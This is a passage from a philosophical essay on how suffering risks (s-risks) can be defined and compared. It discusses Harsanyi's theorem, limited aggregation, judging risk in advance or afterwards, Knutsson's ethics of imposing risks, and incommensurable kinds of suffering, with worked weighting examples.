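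This measure also makes Z far worse than Y. In a population of a billion where everyone else is at zero, the corresponding weights make Z about 99,500 times as bad as Y. An egalitarian can therefore use the parallel definition, although the difference between D(E) and D(not-E) will depend partly on individuals whom E doesn't affect.

### Harsanyi's theorem

According to a famous argument, anyone who uses expected value is much closer to utilitarianism than this suggests. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with finally giving compelling arguments for it, including one in his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

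Harsanyi's theorem has three main premises. The first is that how good prospects are for each person follows expected utility theory. This means we can assign each outcome a number, the person's utility, so that one prospect is better for that person than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The second is that how good prospects are overall follows the same theory, so we can also rank them overall by an expected value. The third is a Pareto condition. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

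A case with two people shows why a sum follows. Let D(a, b) be the disvalue of an outcome that is bad for Ann to degree a and for Bob to degree b, and let D(0, 0) be zero. In a prospect called Together, a coin toss decides whether both of them suffer or neither does. In Apart, it decides whether Ann suffers alone or Bob does. Ann has a one-half chance of suffering in both prospects, and so does Bob. By the Pareto condition, the prospects must be equally bad, and if we measure that by expected disvalue,

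½D(a, b) + ½D(0, 0) = ½D(a, 0) + ½D(0, b).

It follows that D(a, b) = D(a, 0) + D(0, b), so the disvalue of both suffering is the disvalue of Ann's suffering alone plus that of Bob's alone. We measured a in units of Ann's own utility, so a one-half chance of a is as bad for her as a certainty of a/2. By the Pareto condition, the two are also equally bad overall, and the same holds for any other probability. D(a, 0) must then be proportional to a, and D(0, b) to b. Total disvalue is therefore a weighted sum, D(a, b) = va + wb. If we can also compare Ann's utility with Bob's, and if it makes no difference which of them is in which position, the weights are equal and the sum is utilitarian.

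The definition of s-risks uses only the premise about outcomes as a whole. A non-utilitarian can accept that premise and still have several reasons to reject the Pareto condition.

Things other than welfare might matter. Suppose two futures are equally good for everyone in them, but one contains a great injustice that affects nobody's welfare. The Pareto condition implies that the two futures are equally good. A pluralist who counts injustice as bad in itself has to reject that conclusion.

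Egalitarians may reject the condition when they compare Together with Apart. McCarthy and colleagues explain that some think Together is better because Ann and Bob end up equal whichever way the coin lands. Someone who especially fears large disasters might think Together is worse, since it is the only prospect in which both can suffer. Another egalitarian objection, from the economist Peter Diamond, concerns expected value itself. Diamond holds that tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob suffers is fairer than choosing Bob. But if Ann suffering and Bob suffering are equally bad outcomes, both procedures have the same expected disvalue. Anyone who shares Diamond's view and uses the parallel definition must either count this unfairness as part of the outcome or accept that the definition leaves it out.

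Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, reject a later step. The sum of squares is a prioritarian measure. Ann may be indifferent between a certain loss of 50 and a one-half chance of losing 100, but the sum of squares gives these options expected disvalues of 2,500 and 5,000. A prioritarian would therefore impose the certain loss, even if Ann were the only person in the world.

A long dispute over what Harsanyi proved bears on this case. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that his utilities only represent how good prospects are for someone, and that he gave no reason to think they measure how much welfare the person has. If Ann regards a one-half chance of 100 as twice as bad as a certain 50, then her utilities are the squares, and the sum of squares is a sum of utilities after all. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends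 Harsanyi by denying that words like "well-being" have a precise numerical meaning independent of utility. If she is right, there may be no fact about whether someone who uses the squares is a prioritarian or a utilitarian with a different scale. But the scale still affects which events qualify as s-risks, as it did with Y.

A more basic limitation is that Harsanyi's theorem compares outcomes that contain the same people, while the victims of a typical s-risk would not otherwise exist. If people spread wildlife to a distant planet, for example, the animals that starve there would never have existed otherwise. McCarthy and colleagues describe two familiar beliefs, that a world with one person whose life is full of suffering is worse than an empty world, and that existing can't be worse for a person than not existing. Someone who holds both can't say that creating a trillion miserable animals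 is worse *for* any of them, so their reason for calling it bad must be something other than a principle about what is good or bad for individuals. Harsanyi seems to have thought that his theorem did not extend to populations of different sizes. He used another argument for those and arrived at average utilitarianism.

### Weaker premises

McCarthy and colleagues replace Harsanyi's premises with much weaker ones. Two policies are equally good if each person has the same prospects under both. If a policy guarantees that everyone ends up equally well off, it is as good as the prospect that each person faces. Swapping people's positions within one possible outcome does not change how good a policy is. These premises imply that we should rank policies by the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being each member of the population.

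The result leaves open how to rank such prospects. Ranking them by expected utility gives Harsanyi's sum. Ranking them with extra caution about bad outcomes gives the egalitarian weights from the four-person example, and extreme caution gives maximin, which ranks Y and Z equally. So the weaker premises alone don't imply a sum, or even that the number of people affected matters.

Still, anyone who accepts the premises will find it hard to avoid summing utility. Suppose the premises hold for populations of every size, and the ranking of individual prospects is complete and continuous, meaning roughly that it compares every pair and has no sudden jumps. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the overall ranking also respects stochastic dominance, it ranks policies by expected total utility. Many critics of expected utility accept stochastic dominance, so they would have to give up one of the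 other premises to keep an egalitarian measure.

The version without completeness matters for people who can't always say which of two lives is worse. Their judgments may correspond to several utility functions, and one prospect is then at least as good for someone as another only if every function ranks it at least as high. McCarthy and colleagues show that the overall ranking works the same way, with one total for each function. A policy is at least as good as another if each of its totals is at least as high. So even Harsanyi's kind of utilitarian doesn't need a single number for the disvalue of an outcome, although the parallel definition requires one.

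An earlier paper by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, also drops completeness but doesn't assume that we can compare one person's welfare with another's. Under one of its Pareto conditions, if Ann can't compare two options and everyone else thinks the first is at least as good, society cannot judge that the first is at least as good. With billions of people involved, few options are likely to pass this test. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) continues this work on people with incomplete preferences and lists some of the many replies to Harsanyi's theorem, including several about fairness.

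### Taurek, Scanlon and limited aggregation

All the measures so far except maximin make some use of numbers, but John Taurek denied that numbers should count at all. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines that he has enough of a drug to save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He reasons that each person in the larger group would lose only their own life, not five. He thinks the same about pain, because many people's headaches do not add up to a migraine that anyone feels.

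Nobody in Z suffers more than anybody in Y, so if the groups shared no members and Taurek could rescue only one, he would presumably toss a coin. Most people find it incredible that ten million lives of torment should have no better claim to rescue than a hundred, which is a serious reason to doubt his view. But he could still classify disasters by number of victims, as we classify epidemics by number of cases, without claiming that the bigger ones are worse. He could also agree that Z is worse than Y if Z includes all 100 people in Y, since it would then be worse for many people and better for nobody. But he couldn't say how much worse, which the parallel definition requires.

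T. M. Scanlon limits aggregation but lets numbers count in some cases. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he defends contractualism, on which an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. People may object only on their own behalf, so different people's objections can't be added together. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, however many millions are watching, because no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his. Numbers matter only when the strongest objections on both sides are equal. If we can rescue either one stranger or two, the second of the two could object that tossing a coin treats their life as if it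 made no difference.

Contractualism is a theory of what people owe one another, not of how bad outcomes are, so a contractualist can classify events by expected disvalue and still reject utilitarian conclusions about what to do. Suppose a new technology would slightly improve a trillion lives and condemn one being to torment. If we add up the benefits and harms, the improvements could outweigh the torment. A contractualist instead compares the torment with a single slight improvement and rejects the technology. But the contractualist's case would be hardly any stronger if the technology condemned ten million beings. Contractualism is therefore stricter than utilitarianism about severe suffering but less sensitive to its scale.

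Many people find both extremes hard to accept. They think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but that no number of headaches can. Alex Voorhoeve defends such a view in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He adds up people's claims to help, but counts a claim as relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Roughly, a claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly avoid their own harm instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. For example, you may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to spare yourself a headache.

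Limited aggregation can't supply a measure of disvalue for every kind of harm. Suppose a thousand cases of paralysis outweigh one death, and a billion broken fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paralysis, but broken fingers are irrelevant when someone's life is at stake. If greater weight meant greater disvalue, the fingers would be worse than the paralysis, the paralysis worse than the death, and the death worse than the fingers, and no set of numbers can represent a circular ranking. Voorhoeve can avoid the contradiction because his principle concerns which claims we should satisfy, and he accepts that the answer can depend on the other available options.

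The problem disappears if the definition includes only severe suffering. Claims to avoid comparable torments are all relevant to one another, so Voorhoeve's principle allows us to add them up. The severity condition in Daniel's and Baumann's definitions therefore lets supporters of limited aggregation use the concept of an s-risk. A fixed threshold such as −50 still only roughly matches their view, because it gives no weight to ten million lives at −49, even when nobody else is worse off.

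### Judging a risk before or after the outcome is known

People who refuse to add up claims must also decide how strong a claim is when nobody knows who will suffer. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines that a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other cures each child completely, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick judges each child's claim by the child's prospects before vaccination. A small risk of death may be better for every child than certain paralysis, so he favours the second vaccine, though about a thousand children will die.

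Those who judge the claims after the event object that the deaths of the thousand children, whoever they turn out to be, are worse than a bad leg. Someone who knew their names would choose the vaccine that saves them, and it seems odd that not knowing the names should reverse the choice. Frick can reply that we can justify the second vaccine to every child when we adopt it, but that we could not justify it to the thousand it would fail if we already knew who they were.

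For s-risks, the disagreement over whether to judge complaints in advance or afterwards matters most when each being's risk is small. Suppose a trillion existing beings each have a one in a million chance of torment. If the risks are independent, there will almost certainly be about a million victims. If the risk comes from a single disaster that would strike everyone, there will probably be no victims, but there could be a trillion. The expected total disvalue is the same in both cases, and so is each being's prospect. Judged in advance, each being has only a tiny complaint in either case. Judged afterwards, someone will almost certainly have a full-strength complaint if the risks are independent, but probably no one will if they depend on a single disaster.

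Both sides can classify the single disaster as an s-risk, since the parallel definition depends on how bad the disaster would be if it happened. They disagree about whether running the risk is permissible. Someone who judges risks in advance should also be careful about what "everyone's prospects" means when the victims don't exist yet. Knutsson discusses this problem without relying on contractualism.

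### Knutsson on imposing risks

Knutsson draws on the ethics of risk, the study of when people may expose others to danger, rather than on utilitarianism, contractualism or any other general theory. Christian Munthe, one of the philosophers he relies on, holds that creating a risk always counts morally against an act. Someone who stores explosives unsafely, or encourages a small child to play on a cliff, has done something wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Sven Ove Hansson holds that each person has a right not to be exposed to such risks, though other considerations can override that right. Knutsson relies on a weaker claim, that greater benefits to others are not enough to justify imposing a risk of extreme suffering on people without their consent. On a strict utilitarian view, greater benefits would be enough, so his starting point is incompatible with utilitarianism.

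Knutsson thinks a risk is worse when the victims haven't consented and somebody else benefits. A hermit who goes for a swim risks drowning, but he chose the swim and he gets the enjoyment. Risking another person's life to make a fortune for oneself would be much worse. It also matters whether the benefit relieves something bad or is what Knutsson calls pure. Driving a little too fast may be right if a passenger needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, despite the slight extra danger to pedestrians. Driving that way to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be unjustifiable, or at least much harder to justify. Pure benefits may be rarer than they look, since even entertainment can relieve boredom.

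Knutsson objects on the same grounds to settling space in order to create vast numbers of happy beings. He adds that the possible harm may become more extreme as technology allows more intense suffering, and that the people put at risk without their consent would include some alive today.

Knutsson's most original point is that the good and bad futures would probably contain different individuals, because they are very different histories. If the bad one comes about, its victims will never have had a chance of the happiness in the good one. We couldn't tell them that the gamble between the two futures was worth taking for their own sake, whereas Frick can tell the children this about the second vaccine.

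Knutsson also objects to risking severe suffering for impersonal values, such as scientific progress or the flourishing of a civilisation. He compares this with accepting the misery and death of innocent people for national glory, and doubts that replacing the nation with all of humanity makes it more acceptable. He also sees something selfish in a group trying to prevent its own extinction if doing so increases the risks for later generations.

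Preventing s-risks mostly avoids these problems, because it usually doesn't create new beings or endanger anyone for a pure benefit. Knutsson expects critics to object that the effort would be better spent elsewhere, for example on people who are suffering now. He doesn't accept that objection, but he looks for measures that would both prevent s-risks and help people who are suffering now. For example, he suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which may discourage future wars.

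This approach works well for comparing kinds of conduct, but it is less helpful when there are serious reasons to take a risk. Knutsson describes a standard that any justification must meet but doesn't say how strict it is. Every parent exposes a child to some chance of a terrible life without the child's consent. If the standard is strict enough to rule out space settlement at any probability of disaster, it may rule out having children as well. If it is less strict, we need to know how much risk is too much, and we can't learn that from the list of factors.

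The list also cannot replace a definition of s-risks. If life on another planet developed without human involvement and led to astronomical suffering, nobody would have imposed a risk on anyone, but the outcome would be just as bad for the victims. Knutsson identifies s-risks by the scale and severity of the suffering, and uses his ethics of risk to assess what people do about them. He also thinks the number of victims matters. He describes s-risks as very large numbers of personal disasters, and when he discusses extinction he says that the difference between ten million and ten billion deaths matters.

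### How much the numbers have to matter

At minimum, the definition requires something close to Knutsson's remark about deaths. If two outcomes contain equally severe suffering, the one with far more victims must be far worse. This leaves open whether a million mild pains can outweigh one torment, and whether anyone may impose a risk for the sake of a larger total.

The definition also doesn't require disvalue to double when the number of victims doubles. Suppose 10 million beings will suffer severely whatever happens, and an almost certain event E would add 100 billion more. If disvalue is the square root of the number of victims, each additional victim adds less than the one before, but E still accounts for 99% of the total. E's share can be much smaller if disvalue has a ceiling. For example, if n victims have a disvalue of n ÷ (n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 as n grows, the first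 10 million already bring it to about 0.91. E then accounts for only about 9% of the total, although it multiplies the number of victims by about ten thousand.

Someone who accepts the second measure agrees that more suffering is always worse, but for them E would not count as an s-risk at any plausible threshold. The definition therefore assumes that the badness added by further victims doesn't run out before the numbers become astronomical. Taurek rejects this assumption, as does anyone who judges outcomes only by the worst-off life. Both could use "s-risk" only to describe how many beings suffer.

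## How can outcomes with different kinds of suffering be compared?

All the calculations so far have given each miserable life a single number, such as −100, whatever made it miserable. But an animal starving on a distant planet suffers mainly from hunger and pain, while Greta suffers from months without anyone to talk to. A future with a trillion lives like the animal's and a future with a trillion like Greta's would both be terrible. Anyone who could prevent only one of them would want to know which is worse, and there may be no exact answer.

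### Kinds of suffering

Bodily pain is usually felt in a particular part of the body, and a burn hurts whether or not the victim understands what happened. Grief is about a particular loss. Terror is about a danger that hasn't arrived yet, so it can end as soon as the victim learns there is no danger. Isolation often becomes harder to bear the longer it lasts. Humiliation depends on what the victim thinks of other people's opinions, so a newborn presumably can't feel humiliated, though it can feel pain.

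A hedonist can say that different kinds of suffering are all bad because they feel unpleasant, so comparing them only requires asking how unpleasant each one is. A pluralist may think they are bad for different reasons. Perhaps pain is bad because it hurts, and humiliation because it destroys the victim's self-respect. The pluralist can then agree that an hour of agony is worse than an hour of mild loneliness, but deny that some exact number of lonely hours is as bad as the hour of agony.

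Pluralism doesn't prove that there is no exact exchange rate between different kinds of suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, calls pluralism the most obvious argument for that conclusion, but adds that things can differ greatly in character and still be comparable. The fact that less pain can't make up for a bereavement doesn't prove it either. The philosopher James Griffin warns against confusing irreplaceable things with incomparable ones. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

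Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says philosophers have used "incommensurable" for a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Some use it when we can say that one thing is better than another but not by how much. Here, two outcomes are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not exactly equal in value.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal in value, any improvement to the legal career would make it the better one. But a slightly higher salary for the lawyer doesn't seem to make it better, so the careers weren't equal. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. R. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

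The argument works for bad outcomes too. Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* describes a case in which you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both, and you have no preference between them. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not avalanche victims. If your mother died, you would rather have the counselling than not, but this doesn't help you decide whom to save.

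Suppose a trillion beings spend a year in pain in one future and a trillion beings spend a year alone in another, and after careful thought we can't call either future worse. If they were equally bad, sparing each being in the first future one minute of pain would make that future less bad than the second. If the choice seems no easier after this change, the two futures were probably not equally bad.

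### Incomparable, on a par, or vague?

One reading is that the futures are incomparable, meaning there is no positive fact about how they compare overall. We can say only how much pain and how much isolation each contains. Raz draws this conclusion about the careers.

Chang thinks the argument overlooks a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but she denies that they are incomparable. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks such a small difference can't make one sculptor comparable with Mozart and the next incomparable, so she concludes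 that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

Critics such as Luke Elson have noticed that Chang's series resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Small steps might also add up to a change in Chang's series.

John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but for others it is indeterminate, even if we count their hairs. "Worse than" could be vague in the same way. One of the two futures would then be worse, or they would be equally bad, but it would be indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that Raz's kind of case can't rule this out, since we would hesitate in the same way if the comparison were merely vague.

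Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Suppose we gradually reduce the pain in one future until it changes from clearly worse than the lonely future to clearly less bad. If the two futures were incommensurable over some range in between, we would expect that range to have blurred edges. At one edge, it would be false that the lonely future is worse, but not quite false that the painful future is worse. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that the painful future is then worse. The range could therefore have only sharp edges, which is hard to believe, so he concludes that there is no such range.

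Other philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Wlodek Rabinowicz also doubts Broome's argument. On his account, one thing is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if we may prefer either. He shows how to add vagueness to such a model, so that some comparisons are vague and others are cases of parity.

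Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reject incomparability. They defend a principle in the logic of comparatives, roughly that if two things are not equally tall, or equally bad, one is taller, or worse, than the other. They admit that some of its consequences may seem absurd, including that everyone has complete preferences. If they are right, the painful future and the lonely one have a definite ranking, though we may not know it. We could then treat the exchange rate as an uncertain quantity and use its average. If the futures are incomparable, there is no true rate to average.

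### Many weightings instead of one

Even if no single exchange rate is correct, many rates may be clearly wrong. Give each outcome a pair of scores, one for pain and one for isolation, and let w be the weight on pain. On that weighting,

disvalue = w × pain + (1 − w) × isolation.

A weighting is admissible if the pluralist theory doesn't rule it out. One outcome is worse than another only if it has more disvalue on every admissible weighting. For example, if pain has weight w, isolation has weight 1 − w, and w can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, then a unit of pain is between a third as bad and three times as bad as a unit of isolation.

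| Outcome | Pain | Isolation | Disvalue at w = 0.25 | Disvalue at w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 8.25 | 6.75 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

B has more disvalue than A when w is below 5/9 and less when w is above it. At w = 5/9, both have about 7.3 units. Neither outcome is worse than the other, but they aren't equally bad, because the ranking would still depend on w if both of A's scores were 0.1 lower. C is worse than both on every weighting. Checking the two extreme weights is enough to show this, because disvalue changes at a steady rate between them.

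Amartya Sen used this method in 1970 to compare gains and losses for different people. In his example, Nero enjoys playing his fiddle while Rome burns. We may be unable to compare Nero's pleasure exactly with another Roman's misery, but the Romans' total welfare can still fall under every set of weights we are willing to consider. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked.

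For outcomes that are uncertain, the economist Robert Aumann had already looked for a theory of this kind. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept close to the usual theory of expected utility but dropped the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. He sought a single utility function that never contradicts the comparisons a person does make. In the example, a weight of 0.5 does this, since it gives A 7 units, B 7.5 and C 20. But it also puts B above A in disvalue, and nobody looking at those three numbers could tell which differences reflect real comparisons. (One of the paper's theorems was false as stated. In a correction, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions determines the ranking, as the two extreme weights do here.)

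Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid the loss of information by keeping a set of utility functions, as in McCarthy and colleagues' result without completeness. All the functions must agree before one gamble ranks above another. Dubra and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the possible outcomes, any transitive ranking of gambles has such a set if it satisfies two axioms. The independence axiom requires that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix each with a third in the same proportion. The continuity axiom requires that a comparison that holds all along a sequence of gambles also holds at its limit. This excludes views on which any amount of one kind of suffering outweighs every amount of another.

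The theorem also allows utility functions that are not weighted sums. Pain may be harder to bear for someone who is alone, in which case a life with both pain and isolation is worse than a weighted sum of the two scores would show. A utility function on whole outcomes can include this interaction, and the rule is still to compare outcomes on every function.

Such a set of weightings is compatible with all three readings of the small-improvement argument, but its meaning differs between them. For Broome, each weighting would be one way of making "worse" precise. For Rabinowicz, each would be one of the preferences we are permitted to have. If the outcomes are incomparable, the weightings are only a way to represent which comparisons hold.

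### Classifying without ranking

We can classify an outcome as an s-risk without comparing it with other s-risks. Suppose the threshold is 5 units. A has at least 5.5 on every admissible weighting and B has at least 6.75, so both count, although we can't rank them. C also counts.

With a threshold of 7, C still counts, but A reaches 7 only if w is at least 0.5, and B only if w is at most two thirds. It is therefore indeterminate whether A counts and whether B counts. But under any given weighting, at least one of them counts, because B reaches 7 whenever A doesn't. If we had to choose between A and B, we couldn't be sure of avoiding an s-risk, and we couldn't say which choice would bring one about.

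If "indeterminate" means that "worse" is vague, A is a borderline s-risk, like a borderline case of baldness. If it means that A is incomparable with the threshold, it is false that A is worse, and someone applying the definition strictly would say that A is not an s-risk. A cautious user might count any outcome that passes the threshold on at least one weighting as an s-risk, since overlooking a terrible outcome is probably a bigger mistake than examining one too many.

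However, a number makes a poor threshold, because whether an outcome exceeds it can depend on how we scale the weights. In the example, the weights on pain and isolation add up to one only by convention. We could instead give isolation a weight of one and pain a weight between one third and three. This allows the same trade-offs and gives the same rankings, but A's weighted total now ranges from 7.3 to 34 and B's from 11 to 27, so both always exceed 7. Using another outcome as the benchmark, such as one with 7 units of pain and 7 of isolation, avoids this problem. A is worse than that benchmark whenever a unit of pain is worse than a unit of isolation, whichever convention we use. The absolute definitions of s-risks already have a benchmark of this kind, because the suffering on Earth so far includes pain, isolation and all other kinds of suffering.

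The parallel definition uses a fraction, so the convention cancels out, but the trade-off between pain and isolation may not. Suppose an almost certain event, E, adds A to a future that will contain B anyway. E's share of expected disvalue is 40% at w = 0.25 and about 56% at w = 0.75. E qualifies on every weighting if α is 30%, but whether it qualifies is indeterminate if α is 50%. If the future will otherwise contain nothing bad, the weighting cancels out, as the weight on suffering did in Gloor's mixed future.

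Ranking matters more when we have to choose what to prevent. Sen recommends choosing any option that is not worse than any other available option, so someone who must accept A, B or C may accept either A or B. But a series of such choices can leave us with something worse than what we started with. Suppose we are heading for A, change course to B, and later exchange B for a version of A with slightly more pain. Each change seems permissible, since neither new outcome is worse than the one it replaced. Broome answers that someone who chooses B over A has also, in effect, chosen B over anything worse than A. They may change their minds later, but only if they reject the earlier choice.

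### A coin toss between two kinds of suffering

Another difficulty arises when we don't know which kind of suffering will occur. Caspar Hare presents it as a puzzle in *Take the sugar* (2010). You have no preference between two prizes, and a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes each one goes in. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. You can keep one box, and the question is whether you must take the one with the dollar.

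In the version for suffering, A+ and B+ are slightly better versions of A and B, with 0.1 units less of both pain and isolation. A fair coin determines the outcome under two policies.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected disvalue at w = 0.25 | Expected disvalue at w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B | 6.875 | 7.625 |
| Improved | B+ | A+ | 6.775 | 7.525 |

On every admissible weighting, the improved policy has 0.1 units less expected disvalue than the plain one, so under the every-weighting rule, we should choose it. But however the coin lands, the improved policy doesn't lead to a better outcome than the plain one would have. If it lands heads, we get B+ instead of A, and if it lands tails, we get A+ instead of B. In each case, neither outcome is worse than the other.

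Bales and colleagues defend comparing options separately in each possible state of the world. On their principle, an option is permissible if, in every state, its result is not worse than that of any alternative. Hare himself argues for the same conclusion. If you could look inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, and it seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of yourself.

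Hare leans towards taking the dollar, though. His theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some way of filling in the missing preferences. He argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and that you know of no reason to take the other. He also compares the puzzle with being offered a single closed box, with or without a dollar. You should obviously take the dollar in that case, and both cases offer the same chances of the same results.

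Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also favor the option with the dollar. They reject the argument based on what we would prefer if we knew more, because the same reasoning gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two otherwise identical gambles pays a little extra. You know that you would prefer one of them if you could see the result, but beforehand you should be indifferent. So we can't always adopt the attitude we know we would have with full information.

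Another argument is that the considerations that make outcomes better or worse should matter, rather than whether one outcome is better overall. In the suffering version, the plain policy leads on average to 8 units of pain and 6.5 of isolation, and the improved policy to 7.9 and 6.4, so the improved policy does better on both considerations. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that stochastic dominance also favors the improved policy, even though there is no single expected value to compare.

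Bales and colleagues deny that we can list considerations separately in this way. In their example, a charity offers a choice of two boxes to someone who has lost everything in a fire. Both boxes have the same chances of containing a voucher for formal clothes, a voucher for casual clothes and a free suit, but only the right-hand box has an extra dollar. Counting the items one by one favours the right-hand box. This is the wrong choice, because the left-hand box might combine the suit with the casual voucher, which would be much better than any other result. The example is a good objection to counting considerations separately when they interact. It is not a good objection to the every-weighting rule, which assigns disvalue to whole outcomes and so can include the special value of the combination.

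Their other objection is that prospectism requires a suspiciously exact balance. If the coin lands heads 52% of the time, the improved policy no longer has less expected disvalue on every weighting. At w = 0.25, the slightly higher chance of B+ makes the improved policy worse by about 0.01 units. A defender can reply that the two policies now differ in the kind of suffering they are likely to cause, and that a pluralist should expect no clear answer in such cases.

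State-by-state reasoning has problems of its own. Bales and colleagues find a stronger principle plausible too, on which we must choose an option that is never worse if the alternatives are sometimes worse. Francis and Gustafsson show that a principle of this kind leads in circles. Suppose three policies each assign A+, A and B to three equally likely states, in different orders:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
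|---|---|---|---|
| G | A+ | B | A |
| H | A | A+ | B |
| J | B | A | A+ |

G is better than H in state 1, and neither is better in the other two states, so we must choose G over H. For the same reason, we must choose H over J, and J over G. The three policies give the same chances of the same outcomes, and the every-weighting rule treats them as equally bad. The weaker principle, which only permits options, avoids this circle. Both positions have drawbacks, and *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy all of a few individually plausible constraints.

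Because the parallel definition relies on expected disvalue, a pluralist who uses it with a set of weightings must agree with Hare about how bad the two policies are. The dispute matters less for classification, because A and B both exceed a threshold of 5 on every weighting. Both policies therefore lead to an s-risk however the coin lands, and each policy's expected disvalue also exceeds 5.

### Recording pain in separate categories

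Animal welfare researchers already report some results without combining them into one figure. The Welfare Footprint Project, for example, estimates how long an animal spends in each of four intensities of pain. Annoying pain is easy to ignore most of the time. Hurtful pain makes it harder to function normally, and disabling pain takes over most of the animal's attention. Excruciating pain is more than a person would normally tolerate, even briefly.

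*Quantifying Pain in Laying Hens* (2021) estimates that moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free aviary spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain, about 2,300 hours of hurtful pain and about 4,600 hours of annoying pain over her laying life. The aviary reduces all three kinds of pain, so we can compare the two systems without knowing how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain.

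Some reforms may reduce one kind of pain but increase another. Chickens of a slower-growing breed, for example, might spend less time in disabling pain from leg problems but more time in annoying pain because they live longer. Anyone comparing the breeds then has to weigh the two categories against each other or accept that the breeds are not fully comparable.

The method also sorts suffering by intensity rather than kind. "Pain" covers both psychological and physical suffering, so a hen's hour with a broken bone and an hour of frustration at having no nest can go into the same category. Researchers have to judge that the two are about equally intense, and a pluralist may question that sort of comparison. They also have to infer intensity from behaviour, physiology and the effects of painkillers, because hens can't describe what they feel.

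### What limits the weightings?

Without some limit on the weightings, we could compare almost no outcomes using the every-weighting rule. Suppose w could be anything from 0 to 1. C would still be worse than A and B, because it has more of both kinds of suffering. But a galaxy in agony that contains two lonely people would not count as worse than a peaceful planet that contains three lonely people, because at w = 0 pain doesn't matter and the planet has more disvalue. This would happen more often as we distinguished more kinds of suffering, since the worse outcome would have to be at least as bad as the other in every respect.

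Elizabeth Anderson might accept some of these gaps. She holds that comparing the overall value of two goods can be pointless, as with ranking all the world's works of art, and that such comparisons are neither true nor false if they serve no practical purpose. But people who want to reduce s-risks have limited money and time, so they have a practical reason to ask whether pain or isolation is worse. Chang similarly replies to Anderson that we sometimes need to compare even goods that seem pointless to rank.

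We could try to limit the range of weights by asking people who have experienced both kinds of suffering how they would trade one for the other. Their answers would probably exclude very extreme weights. But people would give different answers, memories of pain fade, hardly anyone has experienced the worst forms of both, and animals and infants can't answer.

A more general method is to start with comparisons that seem clear and reject any weighting that contradicts them. If 4 units of pain and 1 of isolation are clearly worse than 1 unit of pain and 2 of isolation, then w must be above 0.25. If 1 unit of pain and 4 of isolation are clearly worse than 2 units of pain and 1 of isolation, then w must be below 0.75. These two judgments give almost exactly the range in the example. We can then use the range to compare other outcomes, including some too complicated to judge directly.

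This method can't settle an argument between people who find different cases clear, and even one person may be unsure exactly where the clear cases stop. But some classifications don't depend on the exact limits. With a benchmark of 5 units of each kind of suffering, B is worse than the benchmark at any weight from 0 to 1, and A is worse whenever w is above one sixth. With a benchmark of 7 units of each, the limits matter a great deal. Someone who allows only weights between 0.55 and 0.65 will count both A and B as s-risks, while someone who allows anything from 0.25 to 0.75 can't classify either as one.

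## Can some suffering be worse than any amount of milder suffering?

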